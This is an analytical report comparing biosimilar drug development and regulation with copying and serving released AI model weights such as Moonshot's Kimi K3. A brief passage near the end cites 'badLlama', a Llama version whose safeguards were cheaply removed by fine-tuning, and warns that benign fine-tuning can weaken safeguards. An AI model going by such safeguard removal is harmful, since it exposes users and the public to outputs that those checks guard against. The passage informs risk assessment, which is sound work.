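*Streamlining the Development of Biosimilar Medicines* reports that the FDA usually also asked for a comparative efficacy study, a trial that tests whether the biosimilar works as well as the original in patients. Its publisher, the Biosimilars Council, is an industry group that wants fewer such trials. Draft guidance from October 2025 ended the automatic requirement for these studies.

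Amgen's ABP 501, which in 2016 became the first adalimumab biosimilar to win FDA approval, went through the full set of studies. It had the same amino acid sequence as Humira, and Amgen compared the two in healthy volunteers and in patients with psoriasis and rheumatoid arthritis, according to *Pharmacokinetic, Safety, and Immunogenicity Similarity of High‐ and Low‐Concentration Formulations*. *Efficacy and Safety of Adalimumab Biosimilars* describes the arthritis trial of 526 patients. After 24 weeks, 74.6% of those on ABP 501 had improved by at least 20% on a standard scale, compared with 72.4% of those on Humira. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two response rates was 0.954 to 1.133, well within the agreed limits of 0.738 to 1.355.

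Those limits are much wider than the 80% to 125% that regulators apply to a generic's blood levels. With a 72.4% response rate for Humira, they correspond to response rates of 53% to 98% for the copy. The result for ABP 501 was well within the limits, but such a trial can miss modest differences that laboratory tests would reveal.

A biosimilar maker doesn't have to run a trial in every disease the original treats. If it has shown similarity in one disease, it can argue that the result extends to others, using what researchers know about how the drug works in each. The FDA calls this extrapolation. For a drug like adalimumab, which is approved for many conditions, it avoids a lot of trials.

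### Development cost and time

Published estimates mostly put the cost of developing a biosimilar at $100 million to $200 million and the time at seven to ten years. They include figures from Gotham and colleagues, *A Regulatory Perspective on Biosimilar Medicines*, *Accelerating biosimilar market access*, *Biosimilars Targeting Pathogens*, and Agbogbo, Ecker and colleagues (2019) in *Current perspectives on biosimilars*.

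| Source | Biosimilar cost | Biosimilar time | Generic cost | Generic time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gotham and colleagues | $100–200 million | not given | $1–5 million | not given |
| *Accelerating biosimilar market access* | over $150 million | over 8 years | $3 million | about 3 years |
| *A Regulatory Perspective on Biosimilar Medicines* | about 100 times a generic's | 7–8 years | not given | 2–4 years |
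| *Biosimilars Targeting Pathogens* | $100–200 million | 8–10 years | not given | not given |
| Agbogbo and colleagues | 10–20% of the originator's | 8 years | not given | not given |

The agreement on cost is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies rarely publish what they spend and later reviews may be repeating the same early estimate. Gotham and colleagues took their range from a 2009 Federal Trade Commission report, published the year before Congress opened the approval route, so it can't have come from completed American projects. Supporters of reform also give inconsistent figures. BioSpace's *FDA Issues Landmark Biosimilar Guidance Incorporating Regulatory Reforms Advised by Professor Niazi* (2026), a press release from a campaigner for fewer tests, equates a saving of up to 50% with roughly $20 million per product, which implies a total of about $40 million, but it also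 gives the historical cost as $100 million to $200 million.

The figure from Agbogbo and colleagues allows a rough check of the usual range. *Biosimilars 101* cites an estimate that an original biologic costs at least $800 million to develop, and 10% to 20% of that is $80 million to $160 million. The usual range is therefore plausible as an order of magnitude, but it isn't reliable enough for more precise forecasts.

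Sertkaya and colleagues put the total cost of a simple generic at $2.4 million to $7 million, depending on whether they include failures and the cost of capital. It's unclear whether the biosimilar estimates include these, so a biosimilar could cost from about 15 to 80 times as much as a simple generic. It takes at most about twice as long.

*Accelerating biosimilar market access* attributes the extra cost to complex manufacturing, clinical trials and the price of the original, which the copier has to buy for its comparisons. Gotham and colleagues list a Humira price of $707 per dose for the US veterans' health system. If half the patients in the ABP 501 arthritis trial took Humira every two weeks for 24 weeks, their doses would have cost about $2.2 million at that price, nearly as much as an entire successful simple generic project. The work also takes a long time because many steps have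 to be done in sequence. A company can't usefully begin clinical trials until it has a settled manufacturing process and a product that matches the original in the laboratory.

### Prices

Once the process works, the protein is fairly cheap to make. Gotham and colleagues cite costs of $20,000 to $300,000 per kilogram for antibodies, including the cost of building the factory. This comes to $1 to $12 for the 40 milligrams in a dose of adalimumab. The estimate leaves out the syringe and the work of filling it, but the gap between cost and price is still large. Gotham and colleagues conclude that high biosimilar prices mostly reflect the cost of reverse-engineering and trials. Limited competition probably also keeps prices high, since companies charge what the market allows regardless of what they spent on development.

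*Biosimilars 101* cites an early Congressional Budget Office estimate that biosimilars would cost 20% to 40% less than the originals. It also reports discounts of roughly 10% to 35% in the European Union, compared with 70% to 80% for generics.

In June 2026, Duffy said that when Biocon started in biosimilars, a company could hope to charge 40% to 60% of the originator's price. "Now you start at 10% of the originator price," she said, and the price falls by another 10% each year. If each fall is a tenth of the previous year's price, a biosimilar that enters at 10% would sell for about 6% of the originator's price after five years.

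This is one company's account, and Duffy gave it at an event run by Sartorius, a supplier of manufacturing equipment, while urging the audience to help cut costs. She didn't say which drugs or countries she meant. No independent survey of entry prices in 2026 confirms the figure, though other evidence is consistent with it for the largest drugs. Ten biosimilars of Humira entered the American market within a year of its losing exclusivity in 2023, according to Stanton, and AbbVie's American revenue from Humira was about 40% lower in the first quarter of 2024 than a year earlier. That drop could reflect lower prices or fewer units sold, so it doesn't show what the biosimilars cost. *Fundamental changes in regulation to improve access to biosimilars* (Kang, Knezevic and colleagues, 2026) cites the generic manufacturers' trade association's figure of $12.4 billion for American savings in 2023,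 about a third of all the savings since 2015. These savings suggest growing competition, but they are little evidence of the price of any one drug.

An entry price of 10% would be close to what Conrad and Lutter found for generics with six makers. It is also feasible, because a tenth of $707 is about $71, still well above the cost of the protein. Companies that have already paid for development will keep selling as long as the price covers their continuing costs, so heavy spending on the first copy doesn't guarantee high prices later.

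The cost of developing a biosimilar limits which drugs attract copies. Suppose a company earns $50 on each dose after production and distribution costs. To recover $150 million in development costs, it has to sell 3 million doses, enough to treat about 115,000 people with adalimumab for a year. A generic maker that earns the same margin and has $6 million to recover needs to sell only 120,000 doses. Low prices could therefore discourage companies from copying biologics with few patients, even while copies of the best-selling ones become cheap. As of March 2026, Kang and colleagues' paper listed approved biosimilars for 20 biologics in the United States and 26 in the European Union.

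### How copyable a biologic is

A company copying a biologic has a sample of the product and knows the protein's amino acid sequence, but it has to develop its own cells and manufacturing process. The copy counts as "the same" if its important properties fall within ranges based on the original and any remaining differences don't matter to patients. The first copy takes most of a decade and probably costs more than $100 million. After that, the company can grow more cells from its own frozen stock and make each dose cheaply, as long as it keeps every batch within limits.

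FDA approval alone doesn't give a biosimilar the automatic substitution that helps generics. The law has a separate category of "interchangeable" biosimilars, which a pharmacist may supply without asking the prescriber. To qualify, a company must show that its product can be expected to produce the same clinical result as the original in any given patient and, for drugs that patients take repeatedly, that switching between the two adds no risk. Without that status, a biosimilar maker generally has to convince doctors, hospitals and insurers as well as the FDA.

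## Whether "the process is the product" is true of biologics

The biologics industry has long said that "the process is the product": change the cells or the way they grow, and the result is a different drug. Anyone who likens an AI training run to a biologic relies on this idea too, because it implies that a rival without the recipe can't make the same thing. But Amgen made ABP 501 with its own cells and its own process, and the FDA still approved it as a biosimilar of Humira. The slogan combines three claims, and they need separate evidence:

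- A different process always gives a different product.
- Laboratory tests can't detect or describe all of the difference.
- The difference matters to patients.

Any of these can be true without the others. A new process might change a protein's sugars in a way that is easy to detect but harmless. Or it might add an impurity that makes people ill and that no standard test is designed to detect. The greatest risk for a manufacturer copying a biologic is a harmful difference it can't detect, because it may learn of the harm only after patients have taken the drug.

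People mean different things by the slogan. GaBI Online's *Why is “the process the product” for biosimilars?* (2009) reports a talk by Theo Dingermann, a professor in Frankfurt, who told pharmacists that a company can copy a manufacturing process very closely but never completely. He added that the resulting drug can still work as well as the original and be as well tolerated. In *Trade Secrets in Biologic Medicine* (2022), the law professor Robin Feldman takes the slogan to mean that the only way to define a biologic is to describe how to make it. Her view is much stronger, since it implies that no amount of testing on the finished drug could replace that description.

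The claim that a different process gives a different product is close to true. HLX03, Henlius's copy of Humira, had a level of high-mannose sugars well outside the range of the Humira batches that Henlius tested. But two batches from one factory also differ, so by a strict enough standard even the originator never makes the same product twice. The dispute, however, is mostly about whether copiers can measure the differences and whether patients would notice them.

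### Price and Rai's argument about trade secrets

Price and Rai followed their short 2015 article on trade secrecy with a full argument in *Manufacturing Barriers to Biologics Competition and Innovation* (2016). Weires, one of their critics, summarises the argument in three premises: variations in manufacturing can change a protein's structure unpredictably, changes in structure can affect the body unpredictably, and the available instruments can't fully describe the structure.

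Together these would make a biologic hard to copy. Suppose a company grows its cells in a slightly different broth from the originator's, and the protein folds or carries its sugars a little differently. If the company's instruments miss the change, it has no reason to adjust the broth. If the change also provokes immune reactions, the company will discover this only in a clinical trial, after spending much of its budget. With the originator's instructions, it could have started from conditions that already worked.

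Unlike a patent, which expires on a known date, a trade secret lasts as long as its owner can keep it. Price and Rai therefore say the barrier to competitors is of "indefinite duration", and they think it also holds back basic research on protein manufacturing. They wanted the government to reward originators for disclosing their methods. The Incidental Economist's *Scientific barriers to entry of biosimilars* describes one possible bargain, in which the originator gets extra exclusivity and competitors may use its process afterwards.

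One objection is that much manufacturing skill is tacit, meaning that experienced staff have it but can't easily write it down. Price and Rai reply that regulators already require companies to describe the manufacturing process in detail when they apply to sell a biologic, so the government holds an accurate account that it could pay the originator to release.

Such an account probably wouldn't help a copier much. For *A qualitative study of biosimilar manufacturer and regulator perceptions on intellectual property* (2020), Druedahl, Almarsdóttir and colleagues interviewed eight medicines regulators in EU countries and 17 people who worked for drug manufacturers, 12 of them for companies that sold biosimilars, between September 2018 and August 2019. The interviewees generally saw trade secrets as an obstacle that a biosimilar maker could overcome, and were more worried about patents. They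 said the main steps in producing and purifying an antibody had become fairly standard, and that companies could learn the rest from scientific papers, conference talks, regulators' published assessments and employees who changed jobs. Several doubted that the originator's exact settings would be useful, because those settings suit one factory and one variant of the cells.

Some interviewees thought that secrecy had advanced the science. Biosimilar makers had to work out for themselves which features of a protein mattered, and some of their findings led to requests that originators change their specifications. This is evidence against Price and Rai's view that secrecy holds back knowledge, although it is expensive for biosimilar makers to work out what the originator may already have on file.

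The sample probably makes copying look easier than it is. Company employees could take part only if their firm had at least one approved biologic or biosimilar, so the study left out firms that had tried and failed, and firms that secrecy had deterred from trying. Druedahl and colleagues also couldn't interview any American regulators, and they accept that trade secrets may still stop companies with little experience in biotechnology. Their evidence suggests that secrecy raises the cost of copying more often than it prevents it, which is compatible with a first copy costing more than $100 million.

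### Whether better measurement weakens the slogan

Biosimilar makers were already challenging the slogan before Price and Rai wrote. In PharmTech's *What's More Important, the Process or the Product?* (2011), Mark McCamish of Sandoz, which sells biosimilars, said that his company studied batches of an original drug for three or four years and then designed its own process to match them. Sandoz did not want to reproduce a process that was 10 or 15 years old, and its own was often more efficient. Terry Gerrard, a consultant, said in the article that a copier "may know more about the reference product than the innovator did". Both work in the industry, but biosimilar approvals since then support their claims, at least for the proteins that companies have chosen to copy.

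Rebecca Weires, then a student of law and bioengineering at Stanford, replied to Price and Rai in 2019 that their premises had been reasonable but that scientific advances were making them outdated. For studying structure, she pointed to nuclear magnetic resonance, which uses magnetic fields to work out how atoms are arranged, and whose new forms could handle molecules as large as antibodies. She also pointed to cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules in nearly atomic detail. For effects in the body, she cited computer models that predict whether immune cells will bind to a protein, and artificial lymph nodes in which a company can test the prediction before it pays for a trial.

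Weires's most ambitious proposal was for the FDA to announce a timetable for originators to adopt cell-free synthesis, much as governments set rising fuel-efficiency standards for cars. In this method, manufacturers take the machinery that builds proteins out of the cell and run it in a vessel, which removes the variation that comes from using different cell lines. She also thought the agency should make originators disclose the exact structure of their drugs instead of the process. A copier who had the structure and a predictable way to build it could make "true generic biologics".

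Seven years later, the part of her forecast about measurement looks right. The FDA has come to trust laboratory comparisons more than efficacy trials. But cell-free synthesis hasn't displaced living cells, and the FDA's proposed conditions for skipping efficacy trials still assume that both companies grow their protein in living cells. Immune models haven't replaced tests in people either, and a biosimilar applicant generally still has to check for immune reactions in a clinical study.

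Better instruments also don't make a process easier to design. They can show a company that its antibody has too few high-mannose sugars, but not how to correct this. Measurement reduces the risk of an unpleasant surprise, but the company still has to do much of the trial and error.

### When the originator changes its own process

Originators usually don't repeat their clinical trials when they move production to a new factory, enlarge their tanks or replace raw materials, as they would have to if a new process necessarily made a new drug. Under ICH Q5E, an international guideline that the FDA published in June 2005, they compare batches made before and after the change. The batches must be highly similar, though not necessarily identical, and the company must know enough about the drug to be confident that any differences won't make it less safe or effective. If laboratory tests are enough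 to establish this, the company needs no new trial in patients.

Regulators have accepted some differences that are easy to measure. According to GaBI Online's *Acceptable changes in quality for glycosylated biologicals*, Schiestl and colleagues tested three originals that were on the market between 2007 and 2010: Aranesp, for anaemia, Rituxan, for some cancers and immune diseases, and Enbrel, for arthritis. All three are proteins with attached sugars, and all varied over the period while their labels stayed the same. The change in Rituxan affected sugars that influence how well the antibody kills cells, and its cell-killing activity rose in laboratory tests. Schiestl and colleagues worked for Sandoz, which had an interest in showing that originals vary, but they measured products that anyone could buy.

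This is a problem for an originator that uses the slogan against biosimilars. If Rituxan is the same drug before and after the change, then changing the process doesn't by itself make a new drug, and it is reasonable to consider a copy close enough if it differs from the original by a similar amount.

The originator can fairly answer that it usually changes one step at a time. It has years of records from every stage of production, and it can test the protein partway through the process as well as the finished product. A biosimilar maker replaces the cells, growth medium, tanks and purification all at once, and can study only the originator's finished product. That is a good reason to ask the biosimilar maker for more evidence, but it doesn't show that its product is worse.

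Regulators' acceptance is also limited evidence that patients noticed nothing. An unchanged label means the agency saw no need for a new warning or claim, and perhaps nobody compared patients who took earlier and later batches. Some sugars do matter. In *Fc glycans of therapeutic antibodies as critical quality attributes*, Reusch and Tejada (2015) report that those at the ends of an antibody's chains are critical for safety or effectiveness when the drug works by recruiting the immune system. One regulator told Druedahl and colleagues about an antibody whose potency depends on the share of its molecules that lack a sugar called fucose, so that share must stay steady.

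Regulators sometimes decide that an originator has changed its manufacturing process too much for the result to count as the same product. BioPharm International warns that proteins with complicated sugars can easily fall outside their limits when a company moves to larger tanks, and it treats the FDA's decision on Myozyme as a turning point. Myozyme is an enzyme that Genzyme sold for Pompe disease, a rare muscle disorder. In 2008 the FDA refused to treat enzyme from Genzyme's larger tanks as the same product, because its sugars differed from those of the approved version, and asked for a separate application. European regulators accepted a scaled-up version as Myozyme. In 2014, after reviewing new evidence, the FDA concluded that the American products from large and small tanks were comparable.

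Legal 500's *FDA Finalizes Q&A Guidance On Postapproval Manufacturing Changes* (2026) reports that FDA guidance of 13 October 2026 applies the same ICH Q5E principles to manufacturing changes in all approved biosimilars. This includes interchangeable biosimilars, which the FDA had earlier left out because it had too little experience with them. Under these principles, a company mainly compares its new batches with its own older ones. The original and the copy can therefore each drift over the years, and nobody routinely checks whether they are still as close as they were at approval.

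### Eprex and the harm that tests missed

The best-known evidence that a small change can hurt patients comes from Eprex, a manufactured version of erythropoietin, the hormone that prompts bone marrow to make red blood cells. Johnson & Johnson sold it outside the United States to treat anaemia. In 1998 the company replaced the drug's stabiliser, human albumin, with polysorbate 80, a detergent-like substance, and the amino acid glycine. It did so because European regulators worried that albumin, a blood protein, might carry infections.

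Over the next few years, well over a hundred patients developed pure red cell aplasia. Their immune systems made antibodies against the drug, and the antibodies also blocked the patients' own erythropoietin. Their marrow almost stopped making red cells, and many needed regular transfusions. Most had kidney disease and had injected the drug under the skin.

Investigators never fully settled the cause. One leading explanation is that the polysorbate drew chemicals out of the rubber stoppers in the prefilled syringes, which provoked the immune system. Other possible causes are clumps of protein and poor refrigeration. Cases fell sharply after the company coated the stoppers and doctors stopped injecting kidney patients under the skin, but the two measures overlapped, so it's unclear which was responsible.

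Eprex is good evidence that a change can matter to patients and that the tests of the day could miss it. It is weaker evidence for the slogan as originators use it, because the company had changed the inactive ingredients, while the protein still came from the same kind of cells. The company also knew its own process as well as anyone could and still did not foresee the problem, so a copier with the originator's full instructions would have been no safer.

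An efficacy trial would not have given much protection either. Suppose the reaction affects one patient in 5,000 each year, a rate of the same order as the Eprex cases. In the ABP 501 arthritis trial, about 263 people took the copy for 24 weeks, or roughly 121 patient-years in total. The chance of seeing at least one case would have been about 2%. A company would need about 15,000 patient-years to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Harm this rare is usually discovered only after a drug is on sale, so doctors have to keep reporting side effects and recording which product each patient took.

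### What regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the FDA proposed to stop asking most biosimilar makers for a comparative efficacy study. The agency said these studies take one to three years and cost $24 million on average, yet are usually worse than laboratory tests at finding differences. The notice of the draft, FDA's *Scientific Considerations in Demonstrating Biosimilarity to a Reference Product* (2025), attributes the new approach to ten years of experience with differences between copies and originals and how those differences affect patients.

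*FDA proposes to cut comparative efficacy study requirements for most biosimilars* (Eglovitch, 2025) lists the conditions for skipping the study. The makers of the biosimilar and the original drug must both produce the protein in clonal cell lines, each descended from a single cell, and purify it highly, and laboratory tests must be able to describe it well. Scientists must generally understand how the drug's measurable properties relate to its effect, and the tests must cover those properties. A study of blood levels must also be possible and informative, so a drug that acts locally, such as one injected into the eye, may still need an efficacy trial.

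These conditions show how far the FDA accepts the slogan. It assumes that the copier's process differs from the original, and it drops the trial only where instruments can detect the resulting differences and existing knowledge shows which of them matter to patients.

A second draft, from March 2026, covers studies of blood levels. Companies often test a copy against both the European and American versions of the original, to show that evidence about the European version applies to the American one. The FDA now proposes to accept a comparison with a version approved abroad, without the extra study, where the science supports it. It expects this to save up to half the cost of blood-level studies, or about $20 million, which implies a total of about $40 million. The campaigner's press release that seemed to give $40 million as the whole cost of a biosimilar was probably repeating this figure.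 Even for blood-level studies alone it looks high, since it is more than the cost of the average efficacy trial.

Other regulators have moved in the same direction. European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA revises PK study approach in new biosimilar draft guidance* quotes an EMA draft suggesting that laboratory comparisons and blood-level data "may be sufficient". The dates of the European and Canadian changes below come from *Regulatory Changes Boost Biosimilars Development* (2026), by the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones.

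| Date | Regulator | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | FDA | Efficacy trials no longer routine | Draft |
| March 2026 | EMA | Efficacy trials no longer typically required | In use |
| March 2026 | FDA | Fewer studies of blood levels | Draft |
| May 2026 | Health Canada | Efficacy trials no longer typically required | In use |
| October 2026 | FDA | Rules for biosimilar makers' own process changes | Final |

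When the October 2025 draft was launched, FDA Commissioner Marty Makary expected a final version within three to six months. In March 2026 the FDA's page still marked it "Draft" and "Not for implementation", and there is no public sign that the agency has since finalised either it or the blood-level draft. Meanwhile, the agency has withdrawn its finalised 2015 guidance on the same subject. Companies can follow the new approach, but it doesn't bind them or the agency.

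FDA Law Blog's *The Tests They Are A-Changing* complains that the October draft does little to help companies judge whether their laboratory evidence will be enough. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes To Eliminate Comparative Clinical Efficiency Studies for Biosimilars*, the agency will generally accept a study of blood levels and an assessment of immune reactions as the legally required clinical evidence. The law firm calls the policy a "calculated risk" because dropping the comparative trials may not bring many more biosimilars to market.

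There is also a scientific reason for caution. By calling laboratory tests more sensitive, the FDA means that they are better at showing that two products differ. *How Analytical Advances Reshape Biologic Patent Strategy* (Nellesen, 2026) reports that an FDA strategy document from September 2026 repeats the point. But tests detect only the kinds of differences they are designed to detect, and measuring a difference doesn't show how it affects patients. This gap in knowledge may be small for a well-studied antibody, but it could be large for a protein whose workings are less clear.

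Early signs suggest that companies are responding to the rule changes. Bennett Jones identified 202 biosimilar submissions and approvals in Canada, the United States and Europe from 2023 to 2026, searched a public register for matching efficacy trials, and found a growing number of applications without one. The firm infers that these applications were cheaper and came sooner. The inference is reasonable, but the register may not list every trial. Products approved in early 2026 were also in development long before the rules changed, so some of the trend must reflect earlier decisions by regulators to excuse particular companies from trials.

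Even if the new policies last, biosimilars won't cost as little to develop as generics. The usual estimate for a biosimilar is $100 million to $200 million, so a company that saved the full $24 million and the full $20 million would still spend between $56 million and $156 million. The lower figure is eight times the highest estimate for a simple generic. Most of the remaining expense comes from building a process and proving that it works, which a change in the rules for trials hardly affects.

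### Drugs on the border between the two regimes

Enoxaparin, which prevents blood clots, is a generic in the United States and a biosimilar in Europe. Sanofi makes the original, Lovenox, by chemically breaking up heparin from pig intestines into a mixture of sugar chains of different lengths. The mixture is too complex to draw as a single structure. American law nevertheless treated it as an ordinary drug, partly because it isn't a protein, so copies could use the generic route. In 2010, after years of objections from Sanofi, the FDA approved a generic from Sandoz and Momenta without asking for a trial of efficacy in patients. European regulators class enoxaparin as a biological medicine because of its source, and in 2016 they approved copies as biosimilars.

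In this case, the FDA applied the slogan only in part. To show that the active ingredient was the same, the copier had to match the mixture's chemical make-up, its building blocks and sequences, its activity in laboratory tests and its effect on clotting in people. The copier also had to start from the same kind of heparin and break it up with the same kind of chemistry. Similar chemistry leaves similar marks on the chains, so evidence about the process covered some of what the instruments might have missed. The copier needed the general method, which Sanofi couldn't hide, but not the exact settings of Sanofi's factory.

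Glatiramer, a treatment for multiple sclerosis sold as Copaxone, shows that a drug can be hard to specify even when it is made without living cells. Chemists make it by joining four amino acids into chains of varying length and order, and nobody can fully list the chains in the resulting mixture. The FDA approved a generic in 2015, again without requiring an efficacy trial, after its maker showed that it used the same basic reactions and that its chains had the same characteristic patterns. European regulators wanted more clinical evidence for a copy.

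As chemistry has improved, it has become easier for copies of short proteins, called peptides, to be approved as generics. Glucagon, which raises dangerously low blood sugar, is a chain of 29 amino acids. Eli Lilly made its version in genetically engineered cells, but chemists can now assemble the same chain one amino acid at a time and measure the impurities precisely. In December 2020 the FDA approved a synthetic copy of Lilly's product as a generic. The agency accepted that the active ingredient was the same even though the two companies' processes had almost nothing in common.

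American law classes a protein as a biologic if it has a defined sequence of more than 40 amino acids, so insulin, with 51, is a biologic and glucagon is not. The FDA regulated insulin as an ordinary drug until 23 March 2020, when a provision of the BPCIA made it a biologic, although its molecules and the factories that made them had not changed.

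## Whether released weights are like a generic drug

Copies of glucagon moved into the generic category once chemists could specify the molecule and check that they had made it. By that standard, released AI weights are an even easier case, because a file of numbers is its own specification. The argument that they resemble a generic drug has four premises:

- The file specifies the product completely.
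- Anyone can check that a copy is identical to the original.
- A copier doesn't need to know how the developer made the original.
- Further copies cost almost nothing.

All four are true of the file. They are less true of a working AI service, which also needs chips, electricity and software.

### Copying the file

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte (8 trillion bits) and fits on an ordinary hard drive. A connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second can transfer it in about 2.2 hours.

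Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a larger example. The launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion weights. The model takes up less space per weight than the one-trillion example because Moonshot stores most of the weights in four bits instead of eight. The download is about 1.56 terabytes and takes about three and a half hours at the same speed.

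To check a copy, a computer runs a fixed calculation over the whole file and produces a short number called a checksum. If it matches the original's checksum, the files are the same. With a common 256-bit method, the chance that a damaged file produces the right number by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, while a bioequivalence test allows up to a 5% chance of wrongly passing a generic. A matching checksum shows that the copied model is as good as the original, but doesn't measure how good the original is.

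| | Simple generic tablet | Released weights (1 terabyte) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A tablet and its label | The file itself |
| Work before the first copy | Find a supply of the molecule, develop a formulation, arrange a factory | Download the file |
| Time | About 5 years, including FDA review | About 2.2 hours |
| Chance of success | 53% | Close to 100% |
| Proof of sameness | Laboratory tests or a blood-level study | A checksum |
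| What the user needs | A glass of water | One or two servers with eight accelerators each |

The downloader can also know much less than a generic maker does. NVIDIA, which makes most of the specialised chips that run large models, lists the size of K3's training data and the methods of collecting and labelling it as undisclosed. Hyperstack (2026), a company that rents out chips, still ran K3 on 28 July, and its system was ready for use eleven minutes after the software started. Hyperstack did this within about two days of the release, while a company copying Humira from a vial needs most of a decade.

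People can copy a product from its complete specification without understanding it. Chemists can't reliably tell from a new molecule's structure what it will do in a patient, and nobody can predict a model's behaviour by reading a trillion weights. A model with the same weights may give slightly different answers on different machines, because computers round numbers as they calculate, and the order of the sums depends on the chip and the software.

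### Running the copy

A model runs quickly only if its weights are in the accelerators' own memory. A server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of this memory, according to *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer. One terabyte of weights leaves only 128 gigabytes for everything else, mainly the intermediate results the model needs for each conversation.

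One server is therefore a bare minimum. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide*, which covers an earlier model with one trillion one-byte weights, lists 16 H200s, or two full servers, as the smallest set-up that can handle very long texts. The *moonshotai/Kimi-K2 Usage Guide* from vLLM, a free program that runs models, lists 16 H800s, which are older chips with less memory, for texts half as long.

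K3 needs still more memory. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* (2026), a report by a user of Hugging Face, the site where Moonshot published the files, describes running it on two H200 servers. They produced about 17 tokens a second for a single request and 147 in total for 54 simultaneous requests, but the typical wait for a short reply rose from 28 seconds to 60. The user had first tried a program called vLLM, whose early version for K3 had a fault that filled 130 gigabytes of memory on each chip, when about 98 should have been enough. Another program, SGLang, loaded the same files into 103 gigabytes. The user had a perfect copy of the model in both cases, but got a working service only with SGLang.

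Small operators also pay more per answer. Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 older H100 chips at $64 an hour, or $2 per chip. At that rate, the user's 16 chips would cost $32 an hour and produce about 530,000 tokens, so a million tokens would cost about $60, compared with the $15 Moonshot charges. The comparison is rough because the user's H200s are better chips and probably cost more to rent, but the user's system could also have handled more requests.

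Much of the difference probably comes from scale. K3 is a "mixture of experts", a model whose layers contain many blocks of weights, called experts, and use only a few for each token (16 of 896 in K3). With 54 requests in progress, each expert has about one token to process at a time (54 × 16 ÷ 896). The chip has to fetch an expert's weights from memory even for one token, and could apply them to many more in little extra time. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) explains that large clusters lower the cost per token by pooling requests, and describes one with 128 H200s. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for K3, although NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* includes set-ups with as few as 16 of its newer chips.

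A model's answer is more like a tablet than the weights file is, because most customers pay for answers and someone has to produce each one. If we count answers as the copies, each further copy from a large model is cheap but not free to produce.

### Why Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers

Moonshot ran short of chips itself. It launched K3 as an online service in mid-July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers on 19 July, according to Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026). The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026) quotes the company's statement on X that demand had "pushed close to the limits of our current capacity". Moonshot promised to reopen subscriptions in batches as it added chips. In a longer notice, it told users it would reserve its computing power for existing subscribers, according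 to TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026).

K3's weights were not yet public at the time of the halt, although some reports describe the model as already "released". *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) dates their publication to 26 July, a week later. Moonshot ran short of computing power while it still controlled the supply of K3, so the episode is evidence of how much computing power a popular model needs, not of what happens after an open release. Publishing the weights could relieve such a shortage, because other companies could then serve the model on their own chips. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes this as a potential competitive advantage for Moonshot. Subscriptions have probably resumed, since Sacra's *Moonshot AI* (2026) lists October prices of $19 to $199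 a month.

Generic drug shortages can last a long time because new manufacturers take years to enter the market. Hyperstack already had the chips it needed, so it could run Moonshot's K3 model within days. If every provider's chips are busy, another copy of the weights adds no capacity. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, estimated that Moonshot would probably have to spend billions of dollars on chips and energy to serve millions of monthly users. If he is right, supplying K3 on that scale could cost about as much as developing a new drug, even though copying the weights costs almost nothing.

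### Which copies are the same product

An exact copy is the same model, but many copies in use are not exact. One common change is compression, which saves memory by rounding the weights. A four-bit weight can take only 16 values, so if those values are 0.05 apart, 0.137 becomes 0.15. Discoverer gives the size of Kimi K2.6 as about 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and 594 gigabytes in a four-bit version. The four-bit version fits easily on one H200 server. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* gives eight H200s as the minimum for a four-bit model, half as many as Kimi K2 needs at eight bits.

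A compressed copy fails the checksum test, so checking whether it is as good as the original requires comparing their answers on the same tasks, with everything else held constant. *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports speed tests with this kind of control, in which Kimi K2.5 ran on eight accelerators and only the format of the experts' weights and the software that processes them changed. A compressed copy is more like a biosimilar than a generic, because it can be highly similar to the original but someone has to decide which differences matter. K3's four-bit file, however, is itself the original, because Moonshot used that format during the later stages of training.

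Fine-tuning changes a model more deliberately, by training it further on new examples. The result is a new product, much as a chemically modified drug would be. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes coding software, used an earlier Kimi model to help build its Composer 2 agent.

A fine-tuned model can be nearly identical to the original and still differ in an important way. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, describe "badLlama", a version of Meta's Llama with the safeguards removed, and report that a determined person can remove such safeguards for less than $200. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken safeguards. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation,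 and Z.AI, which has little reason to exaggerate this risk because it releases open-weight models. A company that tests the original model therefore can't assume that the results apply to a fine-tuned version.

A restrictive licence limits who may sell a product without changing the product itself, as a patent does for a drug. Moonshot AI allows anyone to copy, modify and sell K3 free of charge, subject to two main conditions. A company that sells access to AI models and has more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months, counting its affiliates, needs a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to a company that uses the model only internally.

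A small start-up can therefore rent out K3 without asking, while a large cloud company, which is more likely to have enough chips, has to negotiate first. This may limit the kind of competition between sellers that makes generics cheap. Drug patents expire, but the K3 licence sets no end date for its conditions. Hosts can also add restrictions. Databricks forbids customers to use Kimi models or their output to build competing models, a condition that isn't in Moonshot's K3 licence.

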